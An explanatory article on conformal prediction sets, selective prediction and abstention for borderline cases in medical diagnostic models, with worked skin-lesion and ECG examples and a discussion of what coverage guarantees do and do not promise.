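# Conformal prediction sets and abstention for borderline cases in medical decision support

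## Borderline cases and the three kinds of answer a model can give

Medical decision support systems help clinicians diagnose and treat patients. A diagnostic model in such a system usually takes an image, a blood result or a heart tracing and names one disease, however doubtful the case. Conformal prediction and selective prediction are two families of statistical methods that allow other answers. With conformal prediction, the model returns a list of diagnoses, called the *prediction set*, and the method tunes these lists to contain the true diagnosis at a rate the developers choose in advance. Selective prediction allows *abstention*, where the model gives no answer. If the case then goes to a clinician or to further testing, the abstention is called a *deferral*.

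The same model scores can produce a single diagnosis, a list of diagnoses or no diagnosis, depending on the rule for turning them into an answer. In an invented example, a GP photographs a dark, uneven patch on a 55-year-old man's back through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier for skin. A model for seven skin conditions scores the photograph 0.55 for a harmless mole, 0.38 for melanoma and 0.07 for the other five conditions together. If the software reports only the top score, the GP reads "mole" and may well send the man home. If it lists every diagnosis that scores at least 0.20, the GP reads "mole or melanoma". If it answers only when the top score reaches 0.80, the GP gets no diagnosis and refers the man to a dermatologist.

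Experts also disagree about such lesions. Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, had eight experienced pathologists examine tissue slides from 792 suspicious lesions, collected at eight German hospitals. All eight agreed on 424 of the lesions, or 53.5%. They all agreed on 10 of the 73 melanomas that had not yet grown into deeper skin. When no diagnosis won five votes, as happened with 72 lesions, the most experienced pathologist chose the label. So for some patients, the "true diagnosis" that researchers use to score a model is one expert's decision.

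### Scores, probabilities and actions

A model that sorts cases into a fixed list of categories is a *classifier*. Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose last layer produces a raw number z for each diagnosis. These numbers are usually converted into scores with softmax, which raises e to the power of each number and divides by the total, so diagnosis i gets the score e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j). The scores are positive and sum to 1, as probabilities do. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that nothing in this arithmetic ties them to how often patients have the disease.

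A *calibrated probability* matches the observed frequency. Of all the lesions to which the model gives a 38% probability of melanoma, about 38% turn out to be melanoma. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) gives an example from weather forecasting. If a forecaster gives a 70–80% chance of rain on 50 days and it rains on 38 of them, the forecasts are about right, whereas rain on only 20 would discredit them. Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful, though. If one lesion in ten at a clinic is melanoma, a program that gives every lesion a 10% probability is perfectly calibrated but can't help a doctor tell which ones are melanoma.

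Developers need three separate sets of data. They train the model on the *training set*, use the *calibration set*, labelled cases kept out of training, to set the threshold for prediction sets or abstention, and measure the finished system's performance on the *test set*. Related cases have to stay in the same set. Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, cut thousands of small images from 299 cervical smears and kept all the images from each smear in the same set. Images from one smear resemble each other, so splitting them across sets would make the system's performance look better than it is.

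A diagnosis is also different from an action. Hullman and colleagues describe a doctor who thinks psoriasis is more likely than melanoma but is still right to follow up as if it were melanoma, because a delay would be so harmful if it were. Let p be the probability of melanoma, M the harm of missing one and B the harm of a needless biopsy. Skipping the biopsy has an expected harm of p × M, and doing it has an expected harm of (1 − p) × B, so biopsy is the better choice whenever p exceeds B / (B + M). If a missed melanoma is 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy, this *treatment threshold* is 1/20, or 5%. If the scores for the man with the dark patch are calibrated, his 38% probability of melanoma is far above the threshold, so biopsy is the better choice even though "mole" is his most likely diagnosis.

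### Four reasons why a case is borderline

**The findings fit several diseases.** Early melanomas and moles can look alike, and more training images won't help a model distinguish them if the photograph lacks the necessary detail. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call abstaining for this reason *ambiguity rejection* in their survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. A prediction set suits this situation best because, unlike abstention, it names the possible diagnoses and so points to the test that would distinguish them.

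Hagos and colleagues tested whether the size of a prediction set reflects disagreement among experts. Four experts labelled 438 cervical images as normal, low-grade change, high-grade change or artefact, and the researchers compared the number of different labels each image received with the size of its prediction set. The two numbers matched for 58% to 93% of images, depending on the network and the conformal method, but only about a third of the sets contained exactly the labels the experts had given. A two-label set is therefore decent evidence that an image is ambiguous, but weaker evidence of which two diagnoses are plausible.

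**The patient is unlike the training data.** A classifier for seven skin conditions spreads its scores over those seven even when the patient has an eighth. This calls for abstention, or *novelty rejection*. Conformal methods can sometimes detect such cases. *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2008) describes a handwritten 6 that a program classified as a 4 with 98.9% "confidence". That figure measured only how strongly the program had ruled out the other nine digits. Its "credibility" was just 1.4%, which meant that 4 was a poor fit too. If prediction sets are allowed to miss the true label 5% of the time, every digit is excluded and the set is empty. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) treats an empty set as a novelty rejection and, when there are only two possible labels, a set containing both as an ambiguity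 rejection.

It would be unwise for a clinic to rely on empty sets to flag unfamiliar inputs, because some common conformal methods never produce them. Larger sets are not a dependable substitute. When Hagos and colleagues gave bone marrow images to their three cervical smear networks, the sets grew for only one network. When they added random noise to the cervical images, the sets again grew for only one, but it was a different network. It is safer to check the input separately before the classifier runs.

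**Data are missing or poor.** A photograph may be blurred, an ECG lead may have come loose, or nobody may have recorded whether a mole has grown. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) showed six dermatologists 190 skin images that five neural networks had all got wrong, mixed with 80 that all five had got right. The dermatologists' agreement with the official labels, measured by kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.61 on the easy images and 0.08 on the hard ones. Wrong labels could explain part of that drop, since networks and dermatologists would both be marked wrong for a correct diagnosis. But the dermatologists also agreed less with each other on the hard images, which labelling errors would not cause. Cino and colleagues name image quality as a primary cause, but their data only partly support this. The dermatologists found 18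 of the 270 images too blurred or poor to diagnose, which is under a tenth of the hard group even if all 18 belonged to it.

When the input is too poor to judge, the model should abstain and the system should ask for better data. A prediction set of "mole or melanoma" would mislead because it looks the same for a sharp photograph of an ambiguous lesion, which needs a biopsy, and a blurred photograph of an obvious mole, which needs retaking. de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) make the same point about heart tracings in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*. If the recording lacks the answer, a second reader in theory gains nothing from it, and the patient needs a new recording or another test. If the model has merely seen too few such patients, a clinician may still be able to read the tracing well. They also warn that current methods cannot reliably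 tell these two sources of doubt apart from the model's output. Testing directly for blur or a loose lead avoids this problem.

**The risk lies near a treatment threshold.** Suppose the model gives a second patient a score of 0.93 for a mole and 0.05 for melanoma. Under the GP's rules, the prediction set is "mole" alone and the top score is well above the 0.80 needed for an answer, so the case isn't marked as doubtful. Yet with a treatment threshold of 5%, the choice between biopsy and reassurance is evenly balanced, and a small error in the melanoma score would change it. For the man with the dark patch, by contrast, the diagnosis is doubtful but the action is clear. Neither a prediction set nor an abstention rule based on the top score shows that a risk is close to the treatment threshold. Identifying such cases requires a calibrated probability and an explicit view of the harms. There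 is a good case for deferral here, since the patient may weigh a scar against a small risk of cancer differently from the person who set the threshold.

### False precision and the non-actionable set

*False precision* is a narrow answer that suggests more certainty than its error rate supports. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, give an extreme example. A model chooses between two diagnoses, and its prediction sets are meant to contain the true one for 90% of patients. Out of 100 patients, 90 get a set with both diagnoses, which cannot be wrong, and 10 get a single diagnosis, which is wrong every time. Suppose another system gives 80 patients a correct single diagnosis, 10 both diagnoses and 10 a wrong single diagnosis, so that about 11% of its single diagnoses are wrong. Both systems meet the 90% target, so meeting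 it does not show how often a single diagnosis is right. In the skin-lesion experiments by Mehrtens and colleagues, single-diagnosis sets were right more often than the target required, but the conformal method did not guarantee this.

A *non-actionable set* is one too broad to change what the clinician does next. When only two diagnoses are possible, a set that contains both rules neither out, and Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues call it a tautology. Gammerman and Vovk had already conceded that a true prediction can be "uninformative and so useless".

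Whether a prediction set is actionable depends on who reads it. "Mole or melanoma" may prompt a GP to refer a patient she would otherwise have reassured, while a dermatologist who has already decided on a biopsy learns nothing from it. A set can also be enough for a single decision without giving a single diagnosis, as when both conditions call for referral to a specialist. *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) therefore goes too far when it describes sets such as "precancerous disorder or oral cancer" as not directly actionable because screening needs a single decision.

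Their remedy shows how avoiding one failure can lead to the other. When the model's top choice is the precancerous category and the set also holds other diagnoses, their rule replaces that choice with the likeliest alternative in the set. On a collection of mouth photographs, the share of oral cancers labelled correctly rose from 64% to 82%, while the share for precancerous disorders fell from 85% to 80%. Catching more cancers may be worth that drop, but the collection holds only 129 cancer images and the percentages are consistent with a test group of 28, so the gain may come down to five images. Overall accuracy after the change was 77%, so more than one label in five was still wrong, and a clinician who sees only the final label cannot tell which labels began as a set of two or three.

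### Origins, and two meanings of "coverage"

Abstention is an older idea than conformal prediction. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, looked for the system with the fewest errors at a given rate of rejected characters. The resulting rule, still named after Chow, rejects a case when the probability of its most likely category falls below a threshold. Conformal prediction came out of work by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their group in the 1990s. An early version appears in Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik's *Learning by Transduction*, a paper from that decade reposted in 2013, which attached to each prediction a measure of the evidence for it. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* later combined the two ideas, describing a medical model that offers guidance on easy cases and leaves difficult ones to the expert.

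Conformal prediction and selective prediction define *coverage* differently. In conformal prediction, it is how often the prediction set contains the true diagnosis. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) gives the selective prediction definition, which is the share of cases that the model answers. Suppose a model answers for 700 of 1,000 patients and gets 14 of those wrong, while prediction sets for the same 1,000 contain the true diagnosis 900 times. Coverage is then 90% in the conformal sense and 70% in the selective sense, and neither number can be converted into the other. From here on, coverage has only the conformal meaning. The share of cases answered, 70% in this example, is the *answer rate*, and the error rate among those answers, here 14 in 700 or 2%, is the *selective error*.

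## How a conformal prediction set is built

For the man with the dark patch, the software listed every diagnosis that scored at least 0.20. Someone had to choose that cut-off, without knowing how often the resulting lists would contain the true diagnosis. Conformal prediction computes the cut-off from the calibration set. The most widely used version, *split conformal prediction*, works with any trained classifier and does not change it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces this version to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues.

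### From calibration cases to a threshold

The method needs a *nonconformity score*, a number for how poorly a diagnosis fits a patient according to the model. The simplest choice is one minus the model's probability for that diagnosis, so a diagnosis with a probability of 0.90 scores 0.10 and one with a probability of 0.06 scores 0.94. (From here on, "score" means a nonconformity score, and "probability" means the model's softmax output, calibrated or not.) The developers then take four steps:

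1. Choose the miscoverage level α, the rate at which sets may miss the true diagnosis.
2. For each of the n calibration cases, compute the score of the true diagnosis.
3. Sort these n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in place k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
4. For a new patient, compute the score of every possible diagnosis and list each one that scores no higher than the threshold.

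Suppose a skin clinic has 19 calibration cases and a model that covers four diagnoses, and wants 90% coverage, so α = 0.10. Then k = 20 × 0.90 = 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.82, a diagnosis enters the set when the model gives it a probability of at least 0.18. Three invented patients illustrate this rule.

| Patient | Mole | Melanoma | Seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless growth) | Basal cell carcinoma | Prediction set |
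|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear case | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Mole |
| Two-way case | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.04 | Mole, melanoma |
| Four-way case | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.22 | All four |

The clear case gets a *singleton*, a set with one diagnosis, and the four-way case gets a *full set*, which contains every diagnosis the model can predict.

The calibration set can be too small for the chosen α. With eight cases and α at 0.10, k is ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, but there is no ninth score. The threshold is then infinite, and every patient's set contains all the labels. A 90% coverage target therefore requires at least nine calibration cases, a 95% target at least 19 and a 99% target at least 99. Even with nine cases, the threshold for a 90% target is the worst score, so one unusual patient can make every set large.

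### Why the set contains the true diagnosis 90% of the time

If the new patient's true diagnosis were known, that patient and the 19 calibration patients would each have a score for their true diagnosis, making 20 scores. We assume that the patients are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order, and that no two scores are equal. The new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being one of the 18 smallest.

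The chance that the new score is among the 18 smallest of the 20 is also the chance that the set contains the true diagnosis. If the new score is below the threshold, which is the 18th smallest calibration score, at most 17 calibration scores are smaller, so it is among the 18 smallest. If it is above the threshold, at least 18 calibration scores are smaller, so it ranks 19th or 20th. Coverage is therefore exactly 18/20, or 90%.

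For calibration sets of other sizes, the same reasoning gives coverage of k/(n + 1). Because k is rounded up, coverage is never below 1 − α, and it exceeds 1 − α by less than 1/(n + 1). Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) give the full proof in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. With the 500 calibration cases they suggest as a moderate number, coverage lies between 90% and 90.2%. Tied scores can raise coverage but not lower it.

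The "+ 1" in the formula accounts for the new patient, who is ranked with the calibration cases in the proof. With ten calibration cases, the plain 90% quantile is the ninth score, and coverage would be 9/11, or 82%. The formula gives the tenth score instead, for coverage of 10/11, or 91%. *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of coronary artery disease, describes the version without the "+ 1". The study had about 60 calibration patients, so the omission would lower coverage only slightly, from 55/61 (90.2%) to 54/61 (88.5%).

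The proof uses exchangeability only to claim that all 20 places are equally likely. Random sampling from one clinic's patients satisfies this assumption. Exchangeability is weaker than independence. If names are drawn from a fixed register without replacement, each draw depends on the earlier ones, yet every order is equally likely. The claim fails if the calibration patients come from a specialist clinic and the new patient from a GP's surgery, since the new score may then tend to rank high or low. It also fails if the developers calibrate on training cases, because a model usually fits those better than new cases and the threshold would be too low.

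Hullman and colleagues point out that the training data can come from a different distribution than the calibration data, so a hospital can take a model trained abroad and calibrate it on its own patients. The proof also doesn't require the model to be accurate. If the scores were random noise, the sets would contain random diagnoses, but just enough of them to reach 90% coverage. A poor model gets the same coverage as a good one but needs larger sets. The 90% is an average over patients and possible calibration sets, so it isn't the probability that a particular patient's set contains the correct diagnosis.

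Holding back calibration cases leaves fewer for training, which is a problem when there are only a few hundred patients. One alternative is to rotate the data, using each patient for training in some rounds and for calibration in another. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, prove a weaker guarantee for two such schemes: coverage of roughly 1 − 2α, or about 80% when the target, 1 − α, is 90%. In their experiments, coverage usually still reached the target.

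With their 297 patients, Lin and colleagues instead repeated the random split 15 times and combined the 15 sets each test patient received. When they kept the labels that appeared in most of the sets, the combined sets contained the true label for 58 of 60 test patients and averaged 1.32 labels. When they kept only labels that appeared in all 15, the average fell to 1.02 labels and the sets contained the true label for 52 of 60, below the 90% target. The rank argument applies to each split on its own, so anyone who combines sets has to check the coverage of the combined sets.

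### Empty sets

The probabilities of the four diagnoses add up to 1, so the largest is at least 0.25. That is above the clinic's cut-off of 0.18, so every patient's set contains at least one diagnosis. With eight diagnoses and the same cut-off, a model could give each one a probability of about 0.125, and the set would be empty. In general, a set can be empty only when the cut-off is higher than one divided by the number of diagnoses. For a cut-off of 0.18, that means six or more diagnoses.

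A different threshold can produce empty sets even with four diagnoses. Suppose the developers improve the model and the 18th smallest calibration score drops from 0.82 to 0.60. A diagnosis now needs a probability of at least 0.40, so the patient with the four-way split gets an empty set. A better model can thus return more empty sets at the same α. An empty set always misses the true diagnosis, but a strong model can return some and still meet its coverage target because it makes few other misses. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016), the source of the simple score, also describes how, when developers demand higher coverage, the region of empty sets shrinks and is eventually replaced by regions where two or more labels overlap.

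Software can fill an empty set with the model's top diagnosis, which can only raise coverage. In a clinic, though, this is a bad idea, and abstaining is better. Patients with empty sets are those whose probabilities are spread most thinly across the diagnoses, and each would get a single diagnosis that looks just like one for a clear case.

### Cumulative scores: APS and RAPS

The proof works for any score that the developers fix before calibration, so they can choose one that gives useful sets. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the simple score gives the smallest sets on average. However, according to Angelopoulos and Bates, its coverage tends to fall below the target for hard groups of patients and rise above it for easy ones. Romano and colleagues attribute this to using the same cut-off for patients with a near-certain diagnosis and patients for whom the model gives every diagnosis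 a similar probability.

Their alternative is *adaptive prediction sets*, or APS. If the probabilities were perfect, one would list diagnoses from the most likely downwards until they added up to 90%. Since real probabilities are imperfect, APS uses the calibration cases to set the stopping point. It scores each diagnosis by adding its own probability to those of all likelier diagnoses. For the two-way patient, mole scores 0.50, melanoma 0.91, seborrhoeic keratosis 0.96 and basal cell carcinoma 1.00.

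Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, add a penalty for length. In their *regularized adaptive prediction sets*, or RAPS, the diagnosis in place r on the patient's list scores

running total + λ × max(0, r − k_reg),

where k_reg is the number of places free of penalty and λ is the charge for each place after that.

Each score needs its own threshold. Suppose that on the same 19 calibration cases the 18th smallest score is 0.97 with APS, and 0.98 with RAPS when each place after the second costs 0.10. The three patients then get these sets:

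| Patient | Simple score, threshold 0.82 | APS, threshold 0.97 | RAPS, threshold 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear case | Mole | Mole, melanoma | Mole, melanoma |
| Two-way case | Mole, melanoma | Mole, melanoma, seborrhoeic keratosis | Mole, melanoma |
| Four-way case | All four | All except basal cell carcinoma | All except basal cell carcinoma |

APS includes melanoma in the clear case's set at a probability of 0.06 but leaves basal cell carcinoma out of the four-way case's set at 0.22. A dermatologist may be glad of the first result and alarmed by the second, but both depend only on where the diagnosis falls in the running total, not on how dangerous the disease is. APS does better than the simple score on the patient with eight equally likely conditions. The simple score gave an empty set, while APS includes seven of the eight at a threshold of 0.97. The penalty in RAPS removes the 5%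 keratosis from the two-way patient's set.

APS in this plain form can also produce empty sets, but when the model is most confident. If the model gives a mole a probability of 0.98, the mole's score is above the threshold of 0.97 and the set is empty. Angelopoulos and Bates avoid this by including the diagnosis that brings the total to or past the threshold, which would add one diagnosis to every APS set in the table.

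The original method of Romano and colleagues uses chance instead. It counts only a random fraction of the last diagnosis's own probability, so that coverage matches the target rather than exceeding it. In their example, three labels have true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the target is 50%. Always listing the top label would give 60% coverage, so the method lists it five times in six on average and otherwise returns an empty set. As a result, two patients with identical photographs could get different sets, which would be hard to defend in a clinic.

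The effect of this choice depends on the number of labels. On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories, Angelopoulos and colleagues got an average of 19 labels per set from APS and two from RAPS, with the same network and the same 90% target. Their explanation is that the order of hundreds of very unlikely labels is mostly noise. When the true label is among these for a few calibration images, APS has to set its threshold high enough to include it, which gives every difficult image a long list.

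Medical models usually have far fewer labels. *A Conformalized Learning of a Prediction Set* (Hirsch and Goldberger, 2024) compared APS and RAPS on images of eight kinds of kidney cell and on CT slices of 11 organs. With randomisation, the penalty in RAPS made almost no difference to set size. Sets for the kidney cells averaged 2.34 labels with APS and 2.32 with RAPS, and sets for the organs averaged 2.29 and 2.26.

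The reported results for APS without randomisation are much worse, at 3.46 and 4.10 labels, but they are hard to reconcile with the described method. An uncalibrated rule, which listed organs in the same order until their total probability reached 90%, averaged 2.65 organs and covered 95% of the images. If APS goes further down the same list, it should cover at least as many images, but it covered only 90%. Empty sets for the most confident images would explain both the low coverage and the high threshold, so comparing the randomised versions is safer.

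Developers can also build medical knowledge into the score. Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes, has five grades of severity, and a set built with an ordinary score can include "mild" and "severe" but skip "moderate". Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, use a running total that starts at the most likely grade and adds only neighbouring ones, so every set is an unbroken range. The rest of the method is unchanged, so with 366 calibration images and a 90% target, the threshold is the 331st smallest score. On photographs from another clinic, with a 95% target and one of their three networks, the average set contained 3.03 grades, compared with 2.89 for APS. That increase seems small, given that a doctor can read each set as a range, such as "somewhere between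 mild and severe".

### Conformal risk control: when a patient has several findings

So far each patient has had one true diagnosis, but a heart tracing may show an old heart attack, a conduction block and a thickened ventricle at once. A set that includes only two of the three is partly right. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to errors that come in degrees. The developers choose a *loss*, a number that measures how bad a set is for a given patient, and the method keeps the average loss at or below α.

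A natural loss here is the share of the patient's findings that the set leaves out. If it contains two of three, the loss is 1/3. The set consists of every finding whose probability reaches a cut-off, and the developers want the highest cut-off, and so the shortest lists, that the loss limit allows. They choose the highest one that satisfies

(total loss over the n calibration patients + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

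where B is the largest loss possible, here 1. In effect, they add one imaginary patient for whom everything goes wrong. With 99 calibration patients and α at 0.10, the 99 losses may add up to 9 at most, because (9 + 1)/100 is 0.10.

The proof resembles the rank argument. Suppose the developers knew the losses of all 100 patients, including the new one, and picked the highest cut-off at which the average loss was at most 10%. That cut-off doesn't depend on the order of the patients. By exchangeability, the new patient is equally likely to be any of the 100, so her expected loss equals the average, which is at most 10%. In reality the developers don't know her loss and assume it is as large as possible, so their cut-off is the same or lower and her set is the same or larger. A larger set never leaves out more findings, so her expected loss is still at most 10%.

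Split conformal prediction is the special case where the loss is 1 if the set misses the single true diagnosis and 0 otherwise. With the skin clinic's 19 cases, (misses + 1)/20 must be at most 0.10, so one miss is allowed, and the threshold is again the 18th smallest score.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on outlines of gut polyps. The loss was the share of polyp pixels that fell outside the outline. They calibrated on 1,000 images, checked the result on 781 others and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. With a limit of 10%, the loss averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points between splits.

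The last step of the proof requires a loss that never rises as the set grows. The share of listed findings that are false breaks this condition, because adding a false finding raises it. If the loss can rise, the guarantee may fail completely. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct such a loss whose average comes arbitrarily close to the worst possible value. They restore the guarantee by replacing the loss at each cut-off with the highest loss at that cut-off or any more cautious one, but this gives needlessly large sets unless the original loss already nearly met the condition.

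*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) treats non-monotonic losses directly. One of its results is a way to correct a model's average prediction within each group of cases, up to an error that shrinks as the calibration set grows and is larger for rare groups. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) constructs rules that improve on existing ones while keeping the limit on the average loss.

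### An ECG example: PTB-XL

In *Evidence-Augmented Conformal Risk Control with Verifier-Gated LLM Reporting*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues applied risk control to PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ten-second electrocardiograms (ECGs) from 18,869 patients. Cardiologists had labelled the recordings, and the study used 23 of the possible labels. The researchers split the collection by patient into ten parts, using eight to develop the network, the ninth for calibration and the tenth, with about 2,200 recordings, for testing. The loss was the share of a recording's labels missing from the prediction set.

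Besides the size of the sets, they report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of listed findings that are real) and recall (the share of real findings that are listed). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), computed over the pooled findings from all test recordings. The precision in the last column follows from the F1 score, the set size and the number of labels per test recording, which is about 1.37 on average.

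| Limit on average share missed (α) | Average share missed in testing | Average findings listed | F1 | Listed findings that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.054 | 4.13 | 0.468 | about 31% |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 2.92 | 0.568 | about 42% |
| 0.20 | 0.201 | 1.95 | 0.645 | about 55% |

The average loss stays close to the limit. It is slightly over at 0.05, which doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and not for each one. But at the 10% limit, more than half of the findings listed for the cardiologist are false. Raising the limit to 20% improves F1 and shortens the lists by a third, but it also doubles the average share of findings missed. F1 gives false and missed findings fixed weights that may not match the harm each does to patients, so a hospital can't choose a limit from F1 alone.

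One test recording illustrates the padding. The cardiologists' labels were an anterior heart attack, a complete right bundle branch block and two other conduction problems. At the 10% limit, the set included every finding with a probability of at least 0.236. The resulting seven findings were all four labels plus a second site of heart attack, a thickened right ventricle and an *incomplete* right bundle branch block. A block can't be both complete and incomplete, but the set can include both because the method evaluates each finding separately.

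Pham and colleagues tried to shorten the lists by looking up the ten most similar recordings in the development data. Their modified score for a finding is (1 − probability) + 0.8 × (1 − support), where support is high when many of these neighbours share the finding. For this patient, the new score removed the incomplete block and the thickened ventricle and kept all four true findings. Over the whole test set, lists shrank only from 2.92 to 2.86 findings, and F1 rose only from 0.568 to 0.574. They also chose the weight of 0.8 using the calibration recordings, whereas the proof requires a score fixed beforehand. With a calibration set this large, the harm is probably slight, and the average share missed in testing was 10.2%, but choosing the weight on separate recordings would have kept the guarantee intact.

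A 10% limit on the average loss can still allow some patients' lists to miss their only correct label. Recordings have an average of 1.37 labels, so most patients have only one or two, and for a patient with one label the loss is either 0 or 100%. "Normal ECG" is also one of the 23 labels and makes up almost a third of the labels in the test set, so leaving it off a healthy person's list counts as much as leaving a heart attack off a sick person's. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that missed findings differ in their consequences, and leave separate limits for each diagnosis to future work.

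## What the coverage figure promises, and to whom

If the skin clinic reports 90% coverage for its prediction sets, it means *marginal coverage*, an average over all the patients it might see and all the calibration sets it might have collected. The GP has one patient in front of her and software that was calibrated once. She may worry far more about melanoma than about moles, and her patients may differ from the clinic's. The average can stay at 90% while coverage is well below that for her patient, for that one calibration, for melanoma, or for her patients as a group.

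### The individual patient

A full set always contains the true diagnosis, provided the model covers the disease, and an empty set never does. Neither kind of set has a 90% chance of being correct, yet both count towards the clinic's 90%. When the GP reads "mole or melanoma", she can tell the man that about nine in ten lists made this way contain the right diagnosis, but not that his own list has a 90% chance of containing it. Hullman and colleagues compare this error to a familiar misreading of 95% confidence intervals, in which researchers apply the 95% to the single interval they have just computed.

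Coverage is an average over all patients, so a high figure can hide poor coverage in a small group. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure, with 95% coverage. If 4% of her patients are under 25, her predictions could be wrong for all of them and still reach 95% overall, as long as coverage among the rest is 99%.

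*Individual coverage* would rule this out. It requires

P(the set contains the true diagnosis | the patient's findings are x) ≥ 1 − α

for practically every possible x. Barber and colleagues cite proofs from 2012 and 2014 that no method can achieve this for every possible distribution of the data, unless its prediction intervals are infinitely long on average. Those proofs concern numerical outcomes such as blood pressure. With a list of diagnoses, the equivalent of an infinite interval is a set that is nearly always full.

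The reason is that no calibration patient has exactly the same photograph as the man with the dark patch. People with almost identical photographs could all have melanoma, or all have moles, and be so rare that none of them appears in the clinic's data. The method would then have the same data in either case and return the same sets. To guarantee 90% coverage for these people whichever disease they have, it must list each of the clinic's four diagnoses at least 90% of the time. The man's set would then contain at least 3.6 diagnoses on average, and so would everyone else's, however clear the case.

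This argument depends on findings that vary continuously, such as the colours in a photograph. If the model knew only a patient's sex and age band, many patients would share findings, and the clinic could calibrate each combination separately. Coverage can also approach the target for each individual as the data grow if researchers assume that similar patients have similar risks. The guarantee then no longer holds for every distribution or for a fixed number of patients.

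Barber and colleagues also examined a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients, however the subgroup is defined. Developers can meet it crudely by aiming for 99.5% coverage overall. The sets then miss at most five patients in 1,000 on average, and even if all five belong to the same subgroup of 100, coverage there is still 95%. But sets with 99.5% coverage tend to be very large, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can meet the requirement with substantially smaller ones. To get smaller sets, developers have to limit in advance which subgroups the guarantee applies to.

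In a 2023 *Nature Medicine* commentary, *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient*, Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues argue that tools tuned for accuracy across a population leave a patient's question "Are you sure?" unanswered. They recommend conformal prediction because it provides a "rigorous assessment of uncertainty for each individual". Hullman and colleagues cite the commentary as an example of misreading the guarantee. The commentary is partly right, because a patient with a headache, its own example, does get a list that depends on her symptoms, and a longer list does suggest greater uncertainty. But the guarantee attached to the list is an average that is the same for everyone. The commentary also describes the method as comparing a new patient with a group of similar ones, whereas ordinary split conformal prediction uses every calibration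 case, similar or not.

All four commentators have since moved closer to their critics. They and 12 others wrote *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* (Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues, 2025), which still calls for rigorous personalized assessments of uncertainty but describes the statistical frameworks for them as "currently incomplete".

Jessica Hullman's blog post *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* lists four misreadings. One is to read coverage as the uncertainty for an individual patient. Some medical papers also wrongly treat the nonconformity score as a detector of unusual patients, although "mole" can get a very low score for a strange photograph if the model is wrongly confident. Others wrongly suggest that newer methods preserve coverage in a changed population without further assumptions.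 According to Hullman, sceptics make the opposite mistake when they dismiss all conformal prediction because its simplest version guarantees coverage only on average.

She doesn't name the sceptics, but the description fits Mehrtens and colleagues, who in their abstract call conformal predictions unreliable under distribution shifts and for subsets of the data. They are more careful in the full text, where they acknowledge that developers can calibrate separately for each disease or patient group, and object mainly to how many labelled cases this takes.

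### A single calibration set

A clinic usually calibrates its software once and then applies the same threshold to every patient after that. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that the 90% average would describe the clinic's results only if it kept recalibrating on fresh cases. With one small calibration set, the coverage its patients get depends partly on chance.

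If the scores are continuous, the coverage that a calibration set happens to give follows a known distribution. Each calibration score can be restated as the share of all patients whose true diagnosis scores lower, so a score higher than 70% of them becomes 0.70. The n calibration scores then behave like n random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The threshold is the kth smallest, and its value on this scale is the coverage. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows that this value has a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Its mean is k/(n + 1), the figure from the rank argument. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the usual guarantee controls only this mean, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration set gives poor coverage.

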